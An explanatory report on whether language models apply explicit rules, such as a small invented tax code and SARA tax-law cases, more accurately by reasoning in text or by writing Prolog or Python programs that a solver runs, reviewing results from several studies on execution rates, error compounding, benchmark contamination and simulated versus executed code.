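# Writing a program or answering directly: how language models apply explicit rules to facts

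## Rules, facts and the two ways of answering

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about rules in two ways. It can reason through the rules in text and state a result, or it can write a short program containing the rules and the facts, which other software uses to work out the answer. The choice matters whenever someone has to apply a tax code, an airline's conditions or an immigration statute to a particular person. Researchers have compared the two methods, mostly in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results.

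This report is about rule-based questions, whose answers follow from applying stated rules to the stated facts of a case. They make up a small part of law. The difficulty is in finding the rules that apply, reading them exactly and completing the calculation. Answering them doesn't require weighing precedents or arguing over vague words.

In a small invented tax code, taxable income is wages less $2,000 for each dependant. A child is a dependant only if under 19. The tax is 10% of the first $10,000 of taxable income and 20% of the rest. Ann earned $30,000 and has two children, Ben, who is 17, and Cara, who is 20. How much does she owe?

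In direct answering, the model gives the answer itself, usually after reasoning in text (called a chain of thought), and no program is run. In a correct answer, Ben counts as a dependant because he is under 19, but Cara does not because she is 20. One dependant reduces Ann's taxable income to $28,000. She owes $1,000 on the first $10,000 and $3,600 on the remaining $18,000, for a total of $4,600. The model produces each step, including the arithmetic, the same way it produces any other text.

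### The same case as a program

In program synthesis the model writes a program that encodes the rules and the facts, and a solver computes the answer. "Solver" here covers any external engine that works out the consequences of a formal input. Most of the studies on statutes use Prolog, a logic programming language whose first version Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, date to 1972. Ann's case might look like this:

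```
wages(ann, 30000).
child(ann, ben).
child(ann, cara).
age(ben, 17).
age(cara, 20).

dependant(P, C) :- child(P, C), age(C, A), A < 19.

taxable(P, T) :-
    wages(P, W),
    findall(C, dependant(P, C), List), length(List, N),
    T is W - 2000 * N.

tax(P, X) :- taxable(P, T), T =< 10000, X is T * 10 / 100.
tax(P, X) :- taxable(P, T), T > 10000,
             X is 1000 + (T - 10000) * 20 / 100.
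```

The first five lines are facts. The rest are rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Lower-case words name particular things or relations, and capitalized words are variables, which can stand for anything. Under the `dependant` rule, C is a dependant of P if C is a child of P, the age of C is A, and A is less than 19. The `findall` line collects everyone who meets that description, and `length` counts them.

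To find Ann's tax, a user gives the Prolog engine the query `tax(ann, X)`, where X stands for the unknown amount. The engine works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions that would establish it. It takes the first rule whose conclusion matches the query and goes through that rule's conditions from left to right. To work out Ann's taxable income, it needs her wages, which are given as a fact, and her dependants, which it finds by checking her children's ages. Ben is 17, so the comparison with 19 succeeds and he goes on the list. Cara is 20, so the comparison fails. The engine backs up to look for another child, finds none and closes the list with only Ben on it. Taxable income comes to 28,000, so the next condition in the first tax rule, that taxable income be at most 10,000, fails. The engine then tries the second rule and returns 4600. Körner and colleagues count this depth-first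 search, which follows one line of proof as far as it will go before trying another, among the features that any Prolog must have.

No line of the program states that Cara is not a dependant. The engine leaves her out because it cannot show that she is one. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. Logicians call the operation negation as failure, and the supposition behind it, that the program contains everything relevant, the closed-world assumption. (It is unforgiving: delete the line with Ben's age, and the program runs just as smoothly and returns 5000.)

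The convention suits much legislation. Drafters often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and if nobody can show that an exception covers a person, it is natural to assume that none does. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) relied on this in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, where they translated a large part of the act into Prolog-style rules. They also found a place where the convention gives the wrong result. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a citizen or settled parent unless someone shows the contrary. As a condition in a rule, that becomes "not (the child was not born to a qualifying parent)". Suppose that the parents are unknown and the programmer treats both negations as failure to prove. The engine cannot show that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that the child was not born to a qualifying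 parent. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies the child citizenship, which is the opposite of what the drafters intended.

Kowalski, one of the team, described the general problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*: the programmer writes only the "if" half of a definition, and negation as failure adds the "only if" half whether or not anyone meant it. Kowalski suggested restricting the convention to concepts whose list of rules someone has expressly declared complete. The convention does no harm for Ann's tax code, because the code gives the only way to be a dependant.

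Some test collections drop the closed-world assumption and allow a third answer, "uncertain", for a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) uses one closed-world set, ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and two open-world sets, ProofWriter and FOLIO, which have three. A blind guess is right half the time on ProntoQA and a third of the time on the other two, so a score of 60% is much further above chance on ProofWriter and FOLIO.

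### Programs that run and programs that are right

Program synthesis can fail at two points, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Some programs do not run, or return nothing in the required form. Others run without complaint and give a wrong answer because they misstate the rules or the facts. Beiser and colleagues define a measure for each. Let D be the number of questions, E the number of programs that run and return an answer in the required form, and T the number of those whose answer is correct. Then:

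- execution rate = E / D
- execution accuracy = T / E
- overall accuracy = T / D = (E / D) × (T / E)

The E cancels, and overall accuracy is simply execution rate times execution accuracy.

Two models can get about the same number of cases right even if one gives far fewer usable answers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026), several models wrote complete Prolog programs for 100 tax cases. A case counted as an abstention, meaning it had no usable answer, if the program failed, gave its result in the wrong form or ran for more than ten seconds. DeepSeek-R1 got 38 cases right and GPT-4.1 got 39. R1 gave usable answers in only 48 cases, but 79% of them were correct (0.48 × 0.79 = 0.38), whereas GPT-4.1 gave usable answers in 70 cases, of which 56% were correct (0.70 × 0.56 = 0.39). The difference would matter to a taxpayer,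 because GPT-4.1 produced a wrong amount in 31 cases and R1 in 10.

Multiplying execution rate by execution accuracy gives a system's overall accuracy only if a program that fails to run scores nothing. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model answer by chain of thought whenever its code will not run. On AR-LSAT, a collection of puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4's translations had an execution rate of 32.6% and an execution accuracy of 60.0%. The product is just under 20%, but the reported accuracy is 43.0%. The rest comes from the two thirds of the questions that the model answered in text. If it got 35.1% of those right, its chain-of-thought score on the whole set, they would add nearly 24 points, bringing the total to within a fraction of a point of the reported figure. On that estimate, the model produced more than half of the system's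 correct answers without the solver.

### How much the model has to translate

Ann's program contains five lines of facts and a larger block of rules. In whole-program translation, the model must write both in code. In facts-only translation, the model writes only the lines about Ann, Ben and Cara, and the rules are supplied as reference rules, an encoding that people have checked (some papers call it "gold statutes"). This is a much smaller job because the model doesn't have to encode the statute's cross-references and exceptions, but someone who knows both the law and Prolog well must have done so beforehand.

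It also requires the model to use another person's vocabulary. If the reference rules use `age(ben, 17)` and the model writes `years_old(ben, 17)`, the two won't match, even if the model's version is sensible. The model can learn the expected names from exemplars, which are worked examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt includes exemplars, while a zero-shot prompt has none. As Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAL*, a few inputs, each followed by the desired output, come before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without itself being changed. For Ann's case, an exemplar might be a paragraph about another family followed by its facts in Prolog, so the model can learn to write ages with `age`. An exemplar for direct answering would show the reasoning in sentences.

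Jurayj and colleagues gave their models five exemplars for each facts-only case. A smaller model, OpenAI's o4-mini, chose them from the other 99 cases by similarity of logical structure, and each came with its hand-made Prolog translation. The whole-program runs had neither exemplars nor reference rules, so a gap between the two conditions' scores does not by itself show whether the exemplars or the rules helped.

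### From the British Nationality Act to language models

People were writing statutes as logic programs long before language models could. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, named the nationality project at Imperial College London among the first and best known of these efforts and described its successors as mostly European. The London group, Sergot and colleagues, chose an act so new that no case law yet complicated it. Their program got its facts by questioning the user ("Is it true that Peter was born in the U.K.?") and could display the rule behind any question or conclusion. They handled vague requirements such as good character in the simplest way, by assuming that the condition held and attaching it to the answer, so the program would conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They called the work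 an experiment and tried the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people.

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) describes early projects that translated statutes into Prolog. One translated most of the British Nationality Act into around 150 rules, and another, from 1987, covered part of Canada's Income Tax Act. As far as Holzenberger and colleagues knew, none of these projects came with a set of test cases. Their dataset, SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), supplied one.

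SARA consists of nine sections of the US tax code, covering topics such as tax rates, marriage, dependants, deductions and unemployment tax. The researchers edited the sections to refer only to one another, so the answers are not those of current American law. For each subsection they wrote one short case in which it applies and one in which it does not, for a total of 276 yes/no cases. Another 100 numeric cases ask how much tax a person owes and may involve any of the nine sections. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 come from these 100 cases. The text keeps much of what makes real statutes awkward, including provisions that apply only in certain years, exceptions, and instructions to reread another paragraph with "$750" in place of "$600".

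The team then translated all of it into Prolog by hand, using 61 basic predicates for the facts. For instance, each marriage has its own name, and separate facts link that name to the two spouses and the date. The program answers each case with a single query and gets every case right. This shows that the questions have definite answers and that Prolog can express the rules, but it doesn't test whether a machine can read the text, because people had already done the reading. BERT, a language model of the time that worked from the text alone, scored between 48% and 55% on the yes/no cases, where guessing gives 50%, and did no better with the statute than without it. Its numeric scores can't be compared with later ones, because Holzenberger and colleagues accepted any amount that was off by less than $5,000 or 10% of the tax due, whichever was greater, while Jurayj and colleagues required the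 answer to be correct to the dollar.

A year later, *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) introduced a second version of SARA and divided the work into four tasks. The first three need only the statute: finding the placeholders in a subsection ("a taxpayer", "the taxable year"), working out which of them refer to the same thing, and tracing how the subsections depend on one another. Only the fourth, filling the placeholders with values, involves a particular case. The first three correspond roughly to writing the rules, which someone can do once per statute, and the fourth to writing the facts, which someone must do again for every taxpayer. SARA remains in use, and the more recent DeonticBench covers airline, housing and immigration rules as well as tax.

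By 2022 language models wrote code well enough to do the translating themselves. Newer models have long since overtaken those used in 2022 and 2023, so the scores from those years are mainly of historical interest, but systems still use the same division of labour. Gao and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's model for code, write Python programs for school arithmetic problems and used the Python interpreter to calculate the answers. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, accuracy rose from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0% with programs. When they replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy was 61% with programs and 23% with chain of thought. They also compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems before and after the change. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

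Such a Python program still has to spell out the steps in order. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates three jobs: parsing the question into formal statements, planning a route to the answer, and executing the plan. With chain of thought the model does all three, and with PAL it hands over only the execution. In SatLM the model writes constraints, and Z3, a constraint solver from Microsoft, does both the planning and the execution. On problems that call for systems of equations, SatLM scored 69.4%, against 43.4% for PAL and 46.5% for chain of thought. On ordinary GSM8K problems it had no advantage over PAL. Prolog falls between the two designs. Its engine finds the way through the rules, but whoever writes a rule must put the conditions in an order that works. In Ann's program, for example, `A < 19` has to come after the condition that looks up A.

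Logic-LM and LINC applied the same idea to logic problems. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, had a choice of four solvers, one for each type of problem. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times, ran the translations through a theorem prover called Prover9 and took a majority vote. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, whose short, regular sentences are computer-generated, and beat chain of thought by 26 points. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Logic-LM did clearly worse than reasoning in text on ProntoQA. All of GPT-4's programs ran, but only 83.2% of the answers were right, compared with 98.8% when the same model reasoned in text.

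## Where exactness is lost when a model applies rules in text

Working out Ann's tax in text takes eight small steps: two age checks, a count of dependants, a subtraction, a choice of rates, two tax calculations and a final sum. A mistake in any of them will usually change the result. For example, if the model counts Cara as a dependant, Ann's bill comes to $4,200 instead of $4,600.

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the others. The probability that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. A model that gets 95% of steps right would get Ann's whole case right only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ = 0.66). At 99% per step it would succeed 92% of the time, but the chance falls below one half once a task reaches 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length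 n at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the longest task it can complete correctly half the time from 69 steps to 693. The improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps.

A mistake in applying a rule is most likely to make the answer wrong when the question asks for an exact amount. If the question is only whether Ann owes more than $4,000, the model that wrongly counted Cara still gives the right answer.

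### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. None of these assumptions holds exactly for language models. Sinha and colleagues tested the formula with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. When they had to reply without reasoning first, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B.

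Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the model's conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Some of the decline remained even with an error-free history, so the length of the conversation also mattered. Larger models were no less prone to repeat their mistakes, but models trained to reason before replying largely avoided the problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, managed 432. Plain addition is therefore unlikely to be why a recent reasoning model gets a dozen-step tax case wrong.

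The formula can also underestimate success. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long series of dependent software requests. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately, so the formula gives a success rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the final result and the earlier results that later ones depend on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a run can recover from an error and still succeed, and that dependence between steps can push the true success rate well above or below pⁿ.

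Both effects could occur in a tax case. A model may recalculate an implausible total. But if it reads "under 19" as "19 or under", it will make the same mistake for every 19-year-old in the family, and checking the arithmetic won't correct it.

### What a transformer can do with and without written steps

Writing out intermediate results can introduce errors, but a model often needs them. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the text so far goes through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write an intermediate result and use it as input for the next token.

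*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes before answering. With no steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only slightly more. If the number grows in proportion to the length, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

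Two of their examples resemble work with statutes. One is deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another, as when a reader follows cross-references to see whether one subsection depends on another. The other is Horn-clause satisfiability, which amounts to deciding what follows from the if-then rules of a basic logic program. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer that writes no steps, or only logarithmically many, cannot solve either problem for inputs of every size, but one that writes polynomially many can. In the proof, each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer: its new state, what it wrote and which way it moved. The transformer reconstructs the machine's memory from these records. In principle, then, a model could do in text everything a Prolog engine does with such rules.

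That doesn't mean any particular model will. Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable weights exist for an idealized transformer, but they say this does not imply that training will find them. The negative results do apply to trained models, but they concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out answering a question about nine sections of tax law in a single pass. The theory also doesn't give an error rate, and a model with enough room to write out a correct derivation may still misread one of its lines.

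*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extended the negative results to any transformer whose chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content. The researchers trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a 60-element mathematical group, where each product depends on the one before. With a written chain, the models solved sequences of every length tested, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the final answer. Erasing the chain also lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. At least for long derivations, the answer depends on the written steps, so an error in them can carry through to the answer.

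### Longer proofs and irrelevant rules

In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses as derivations get longer, with and without a solver. They allowed one attempt per problem, with no repair or voting. In the text condition, the model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. In the solver condition, it translated the problem into first-order logic, fixed rules converted this into the solver's own language, and the solver ran it. If a translation failed, the system guessed at random, so a failed translation still earned a third of a point on average on a question with three choices.

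On standard tests the two methods scored almost the same. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 on ProofWriter, ProntoQA and the ordering puzzles in LogicalDeduction. Averaged over the three tests, the solver's advantage ranged from +0.63 points for Gemini to −0.25 for Claude. Every model scored 100% on ProntoQA by both methods, and scores on the puzzles were slightly higher in text. The 26-point gain that LINC brought GPT-4 on ProofWriter in 2023 had disappeared, mainly because reasoning in text had improved so much that it left little room for a solver to help. Only the solver condition included exemplars (three), but adding exemplars to the text condition changed its scores by less than a point. One smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse with the solver, scoring 45.0% on ProofWriter compared with 98.8% in text.

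None of these tests goes much beyond five inference steps. To test longer derivations, Wang and colleagues generated new problems by building a proof in formal logic, checking it with a prover and having a language model turn it into English. Each answer was true, false or uncertain. The first two columns of results below show overall accuracy. The last two exclude problems whose correct answer is "uncertain" and are calculated from the accuracies reported for each answer.

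| Inference steps | Text, all problems | Solver, all problems | Text, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36.5% | 57.5% |

The paper's main figures, 76.7% with a solver and 62.2% without, are retention ratios rather than accuracies. Each is the accuracy on the longest proofs divided by the accuracy on the shortest (73.7/96.0 and 59.3/95.3).

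They also understate the losses, because both methods got at least 94% of the "uncertain" problems right at every length. This is probably because a system that fails to find a proof tends to answer "uncertain", which is correct whenever no proof exists. Where a proof did exist, text reasoning kept only 39% of its initial accuracy and the solver 61%. The decline in text reasoning looks much like the result of errors compounding over steps. A constant success rate of 94.5% per step would give 92, 80, 65, 52 and 42% at the midpoints of the five length ranges, close to the observed figures except in the last range, where the model did worse. The match is suggestive at best, because problems with longer proofs can be harder in other ways too.

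Wang and colleagues attribute the solver's own decline to translation. A solver doesn't make more inference errors as a proof gets longer, but the model must name more predicates consistently and fill in more rules with the right arguments, and one mismatch can break the proof. A solver therefore removes only some of the errors that accumulate with length.

It is unclear how large the gap would be on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call the solver's advantage an upper bound, because problems created from formal logic may be unusually easy to translate back into it. As a quality check, they also discarded any problem on which a language model answering in text disagreed with the solver. This removed some problems that were hard to answer in text, so it may have made the solver's advantage look smaller.

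They also classified 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers in text, using a vote among four language models. About three quarters were reasoning errors, such as an invalid inference or a misread premise, and 18% relied on invented facts. Invented facts were the more common fault on the shortest problems, but they accounted for only 2 of the 40 errors on the longest. A faulty step can look natural, as in an error by Claude Sonnet 4 on ProofWriter. The premises made Bob green and did not settle whether he was white. The model reasoned that a person has one main colour and concluded that Bob was not white. The correct answer was "unknown", because no premise said that the colours excluded each other.

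Statutes are also difficult because most of their rules are irrelevant to any given person. Wang and colleagues imitated this by adding statements to the problems with six to nine steps. Copies of existing statements with other people's names in them made no consistent difference to either method. Valid but irrelevant facts and rules lowered accuracy, from 83.0% at the lowest amount to 77.0% at the highest in text, and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver. An irrelevant rule doesn't affect a proof once the model has translated it correctly, whereas a model reasoning in text has to keep deciding which rules to follow.

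### Tax cases with new numbers

A test can also make text reasoning look more exact than it is. SARA, the tax dataset, has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases and answers in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for signs of this with a multiple-choice quiz. The model sees four versions of a SARA case and the option "none of these", and has to pick the one that matches the dataset word for word. In a control round all four versions are paraphrases, which reveals the positions that the model seldom chooses. The researchers then put the original in one of those positions and count how often the model finds it. The contamination score corrects for chance:

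κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model picks the original, and pₑ is how often it chose the original's position in the control round. If a model picks the original 70% of the time and chose that position 10% of the time in the control round, κ is 0.6/0.9, or 67%.

The lowest estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4.1 at 30.8%. Models with high scores also tended to do well on SARA's yes/no questions when they answered directly. But those models are mostly newer and more capable, so they might have done well anyway, and a model can recognize the wording of a case without remembering its answer. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

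SARA+ is a set of variants of SARA that no model could have memorized. GPT-5.2 changed numbers in the statutes, making the same changes in the English text and the hand-written Prolog, and changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30% in either direction. Running the altered Prolog gave the new correct answers. People checked all the new rules and some of the new cases. In yes/no questions on the changed cases, true claims state the correct amount and false claims are off by about 1% to 5%. For example, *DeonticBench* (2026) quotes an original SARA claim that Alice's total exemption equals $4,000. A false claim built in the new way might put it at $4,100.

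The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the twelve models. The yes/no questions are those that require a calculation. In the Prolog condition, the models had the reference rules, already updated with any new numbers, and translated only the facts of each case.

| | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, yes/no, direct | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
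| GPT-5, yes/no, Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5, amounts, direct | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-5, amounts, Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1, yes/no, direct | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1, yes/no, Prolog | 94 | 96 | 95 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, direct | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, amounts, direct | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues read falls like GPT-5's, from 98 to 73, as evidence that direct answers on the original SARA rely partly on memory. The steady 95 with Prolog is less remarkable than it looks, because the case descriptions stay the same when only the rules change. GPT-5 has the same facts to translate as before and never has to deal with the new rules. The comparison shows that a system with checked rules can stay accurate when the law changes, but not that GPT-5 could have encoded the change itself.

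Near-miss claims may also explain part of the fall. A model with a roughly correct figure can reject a claim that is far off, but it needs the exact figure to reject one that is off by 2%. When GPT-5 has to give the amount itself, with no claim to mislead it, its score drops only from 80 to 74. If it also found the exact amount in 74% of the yes/no cases and guessed the other 26%, it would get about half of those right and score 74 + 13 = 87. On that estimate, near misses could account for about 11 of the 25 points lost, assuming that the amounts are equally hard to calculate in both sets.

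The version with only the rules changed is a partial check, because it keeps the original claims and adds no offsets. GPT-5 still falls to 85. But near misses can arise there by accident, when a small change to a rate or threshold makes an exactly right claim slightly wrong. A model that remembers the old answer or calculates loosely will accept such a claim. Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not report results for true and false claims separately. Separate results would help distinguish a tendency to accept near misses from a general loss of accuracy.

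Memory is a doubtful explanation for the whole fall in scores. Nine of the twelve models scored at least 95 on the original yes/no questions, and all nine scored between 83 and 86 when either the cases or the rules changed. Their contamination scores made little difference to the size of the fall. Gemini 3 Pro, with a contamination score of 90.5%, fell by 13 and 15 points, and GPT-5.1, at 46.9%, fell by 12 and 13. These similar results suggest that the models got mostly the same questions wrong. Those questions may be near misses, or their altered text may not quite match the altered Prolog. A mismatch would lower only the scores for direct answers, because the answer key comes from the same rules that the Prolog condition uses.

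With both changes in place, GPT-4o judged 80% of the claims correctly, more than GPT-5, although it could calculate only 15% of the amounts. Something other than exact calculation must contribute to its score on the claims, possibly an uneven mix of true and false claims.

Questions that ask for an amount give a firmer comparison, because lucky guesses of yes and near-miss claims don't affect them. When both rules and cases changed, average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 58% to 50% for direct answers and from 83% to 80% for answers through Prolog. Direct answering lost more accuracy, but much less than the yes/no results suggest, and most of the gap between the methods existed before the changes.

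SARA+ also includes paraphrases of 172 yes/no cases that require applying concepts such as who counts as a dependant, but no calculation. GPT-5 lost exactness on these cases when translating them into Prolog. It scored 90% on both versions when answering directly, but 81% on the originals and 82% on the paraphrases when using Prolog.

### Newer models and larger sets of rules

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 240 problems from six fields, with the facts of each case spread over several files. In one setting, the models received a checked list of the rules they needed and only had to apply them. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best average score there, 60.4%. On tax problems it scored 86.4%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.3%. The models could run code at any point, so these scores do not isolate reasoning in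 text, but they show that applying known rules to scattered facts was still far from reliable in October 2026.

The number of steps explains only part of the difficulty. The tax problems involved 12 rules on average, and their longest chain of dependencies averaged 3.7 links. Procurement problems were smaller, at about 9 rules and 2.4 links, yet no model scored above 43.1% on them. GPT-6.1-Sol did not need the list of rules for tax, scoring 85.9% when it had to find them in the original documents. The older GPT-5.5 fell from 75.7% to 61.6% without the list.

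Low scores can also result from flaws in the test. RuleArena is a 2025 collection of problems about airline baggage fees, income tax and basketball transfers. The airline problems require the exact cost of a trip. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) quotes accuracies on these problems from an earlier comparison, ranging from zero for Kimi K2 to 40% for GPT-5.1. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the supplied rules don't specify which of a passenger's bags get the free allowances, and the choice can change the total. The program behind the answer key applies the allowances to the bags on which they save the most. The task doesn't state this convention, so a model can apply every written rule correctly and still fail. The airline cases in *DeonticBench* come from RuleArena, so they may have the same problem wherever a passenger has more bags than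 free allowances.

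## What running the program adds

Writing a program could help a model apply rules in two ways. Code may be a clearer notation for reasoning, because the writer has to name every quantity and condition. Or the benefit may come from the interpreter, which carries out every step exactly. Comparing prose with a program that an interpreter runs can't separate these explanations, because both the notation and the executor change. Researchers can separate them by having the model write the program and then work out in text what it would return. In Ann's case, the model would write the Prolog rules and then check the ages, count the dependants and calculate the tax itself.

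In their 2022 PAL experiments, Gao and colleagues had Codex state each program's result itself instead of running the program in an interpreter. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 4.5 points above its score with no reasoning. But the prompts placed the final answer straight after the program, so Codex apparently had nowhere to write intermediate values, as it could in chain of thought. The low score therefore doesn't show that code is a worse notation than prose.

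Notation affects how well a model writes programs. Gao and colleagues removed the comments from the example programs in their prompts and replaced the variable names with random characters. Neither change affects what an interpreter computes, yet accuracy on questions about dates and coloured objects fell below that of chain of thought, presumably because Codex wrote worse programs.

### The same program, simulated and run

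Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave models room to reason in text both with and without code, under three conditions they call routes. In the prose route, the prompt forbids code, and the model reasons in sentences and answers. In the simulation route, the model writes a Python program, traces it in text and answers, all in one response. In the execution route, a Python interpreter runs the same program, with access to libraries such as NumPy and PuLP. Because simulation and execution share a program, any difference between their scores comes from whether the model or the interpreter runs it.

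The researchers tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks with checkable answers, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, graph problems and scheduling. Each model attempted every problem three times with each method. The models were Codestral, Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Accuracy was 17.21% with prose, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. The difference between prose and simulation has a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61 points, so any benefit from the notation alone was tiny. Execution added 31.47 points over simulation, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. All six models were most accurate with execution, while four did slightly better with simulation than with prose and two did slightly worse.

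The next table groups the tasks by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large input.

| Growth of the work | Problems | Prose | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| log n | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| n | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| n² | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
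| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| n log n, n² log n or n³ | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The NP-hard problems make up a third of the set but account for more than half of execution's advantage. Some of them are integer programs, where the task is to find the best whole-number solution under given constraints. A few lines of Python can pass such a problem to a solver through PuLP. Those lines don't include the solver's search procedure, so a model simulating the program has to do the search itself. For these problems, execution supplies an algorithm as well as exact arithmetic, much as the Prolog engine supplies the search in Ann's case.

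The row of zeros is odd because some of its ten tasks involve sorting, and models of this class can write a working sort. The zeros may come from a mismatch between the programs' output and the expected format. Leaving these tasks out would raise every overall score by about a tenth and wouldn't change the order.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether prose contains useful reasoning that code leaves out. They had models translate their programs back into prose, then gave them each problem again with either the translation or the original prose reasoning. Accuracy was similar with both, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, did worse with translated code, so either the code or the translation had left out something useful. It scored 55.7% with the original reasoning, compared with 50.0% with translated code if the translator had seen five examples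 and 42.4% if it had seen none. With the question alone, it scored 32.7%.

The paper supports the claim with a proof about a simplified linear model. In the model, each piece of reasoning has a core that determines the answer, plus surface features such as names and phrasing. If a linear predictor puts weights v on the surface features, its expected squared error increases by vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance of those features. Prose has all of code's surface variation and some extra, so its added error is at least as large. However, the proof assumes that the extra wording carries no information about the answer. That is plausible for a sorting problem, but prose about a statute may record a doubt about what a term covers, while the program applies one reading without recording the doubt.

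### When simulation beats execution

The advantage of execution combines two opposing effects. Let C be the event that the program returns the correct answer when run. The error rate of execution, counting a missing answer as an error, is then Pr(not C).

Simulation can go wrong whether or not the program is right. Let e_C be the probability that the model answers wrongly although the program is correct, and r the probability that it answers correctly although the program is not. The error rate of simulation is then

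Pr(C) e_C + Pr(not C) (1 − r)

Subtracting the error rate of execution, Pr(not C), leaves

error of simulation − error of execution = Pr(C) e_C − Pr(not C) r

Ann's case illustrates both terms. If the program is correct but the model miscalculates 20% of $18,000, the mistake counts towards e_C. If the program omits Ben's age, the engine returns 5,000. A model tracing the same program can also read the case description, so it may take into account that Ben is 17 and give the correct answer, 4,600, which counts towards r.

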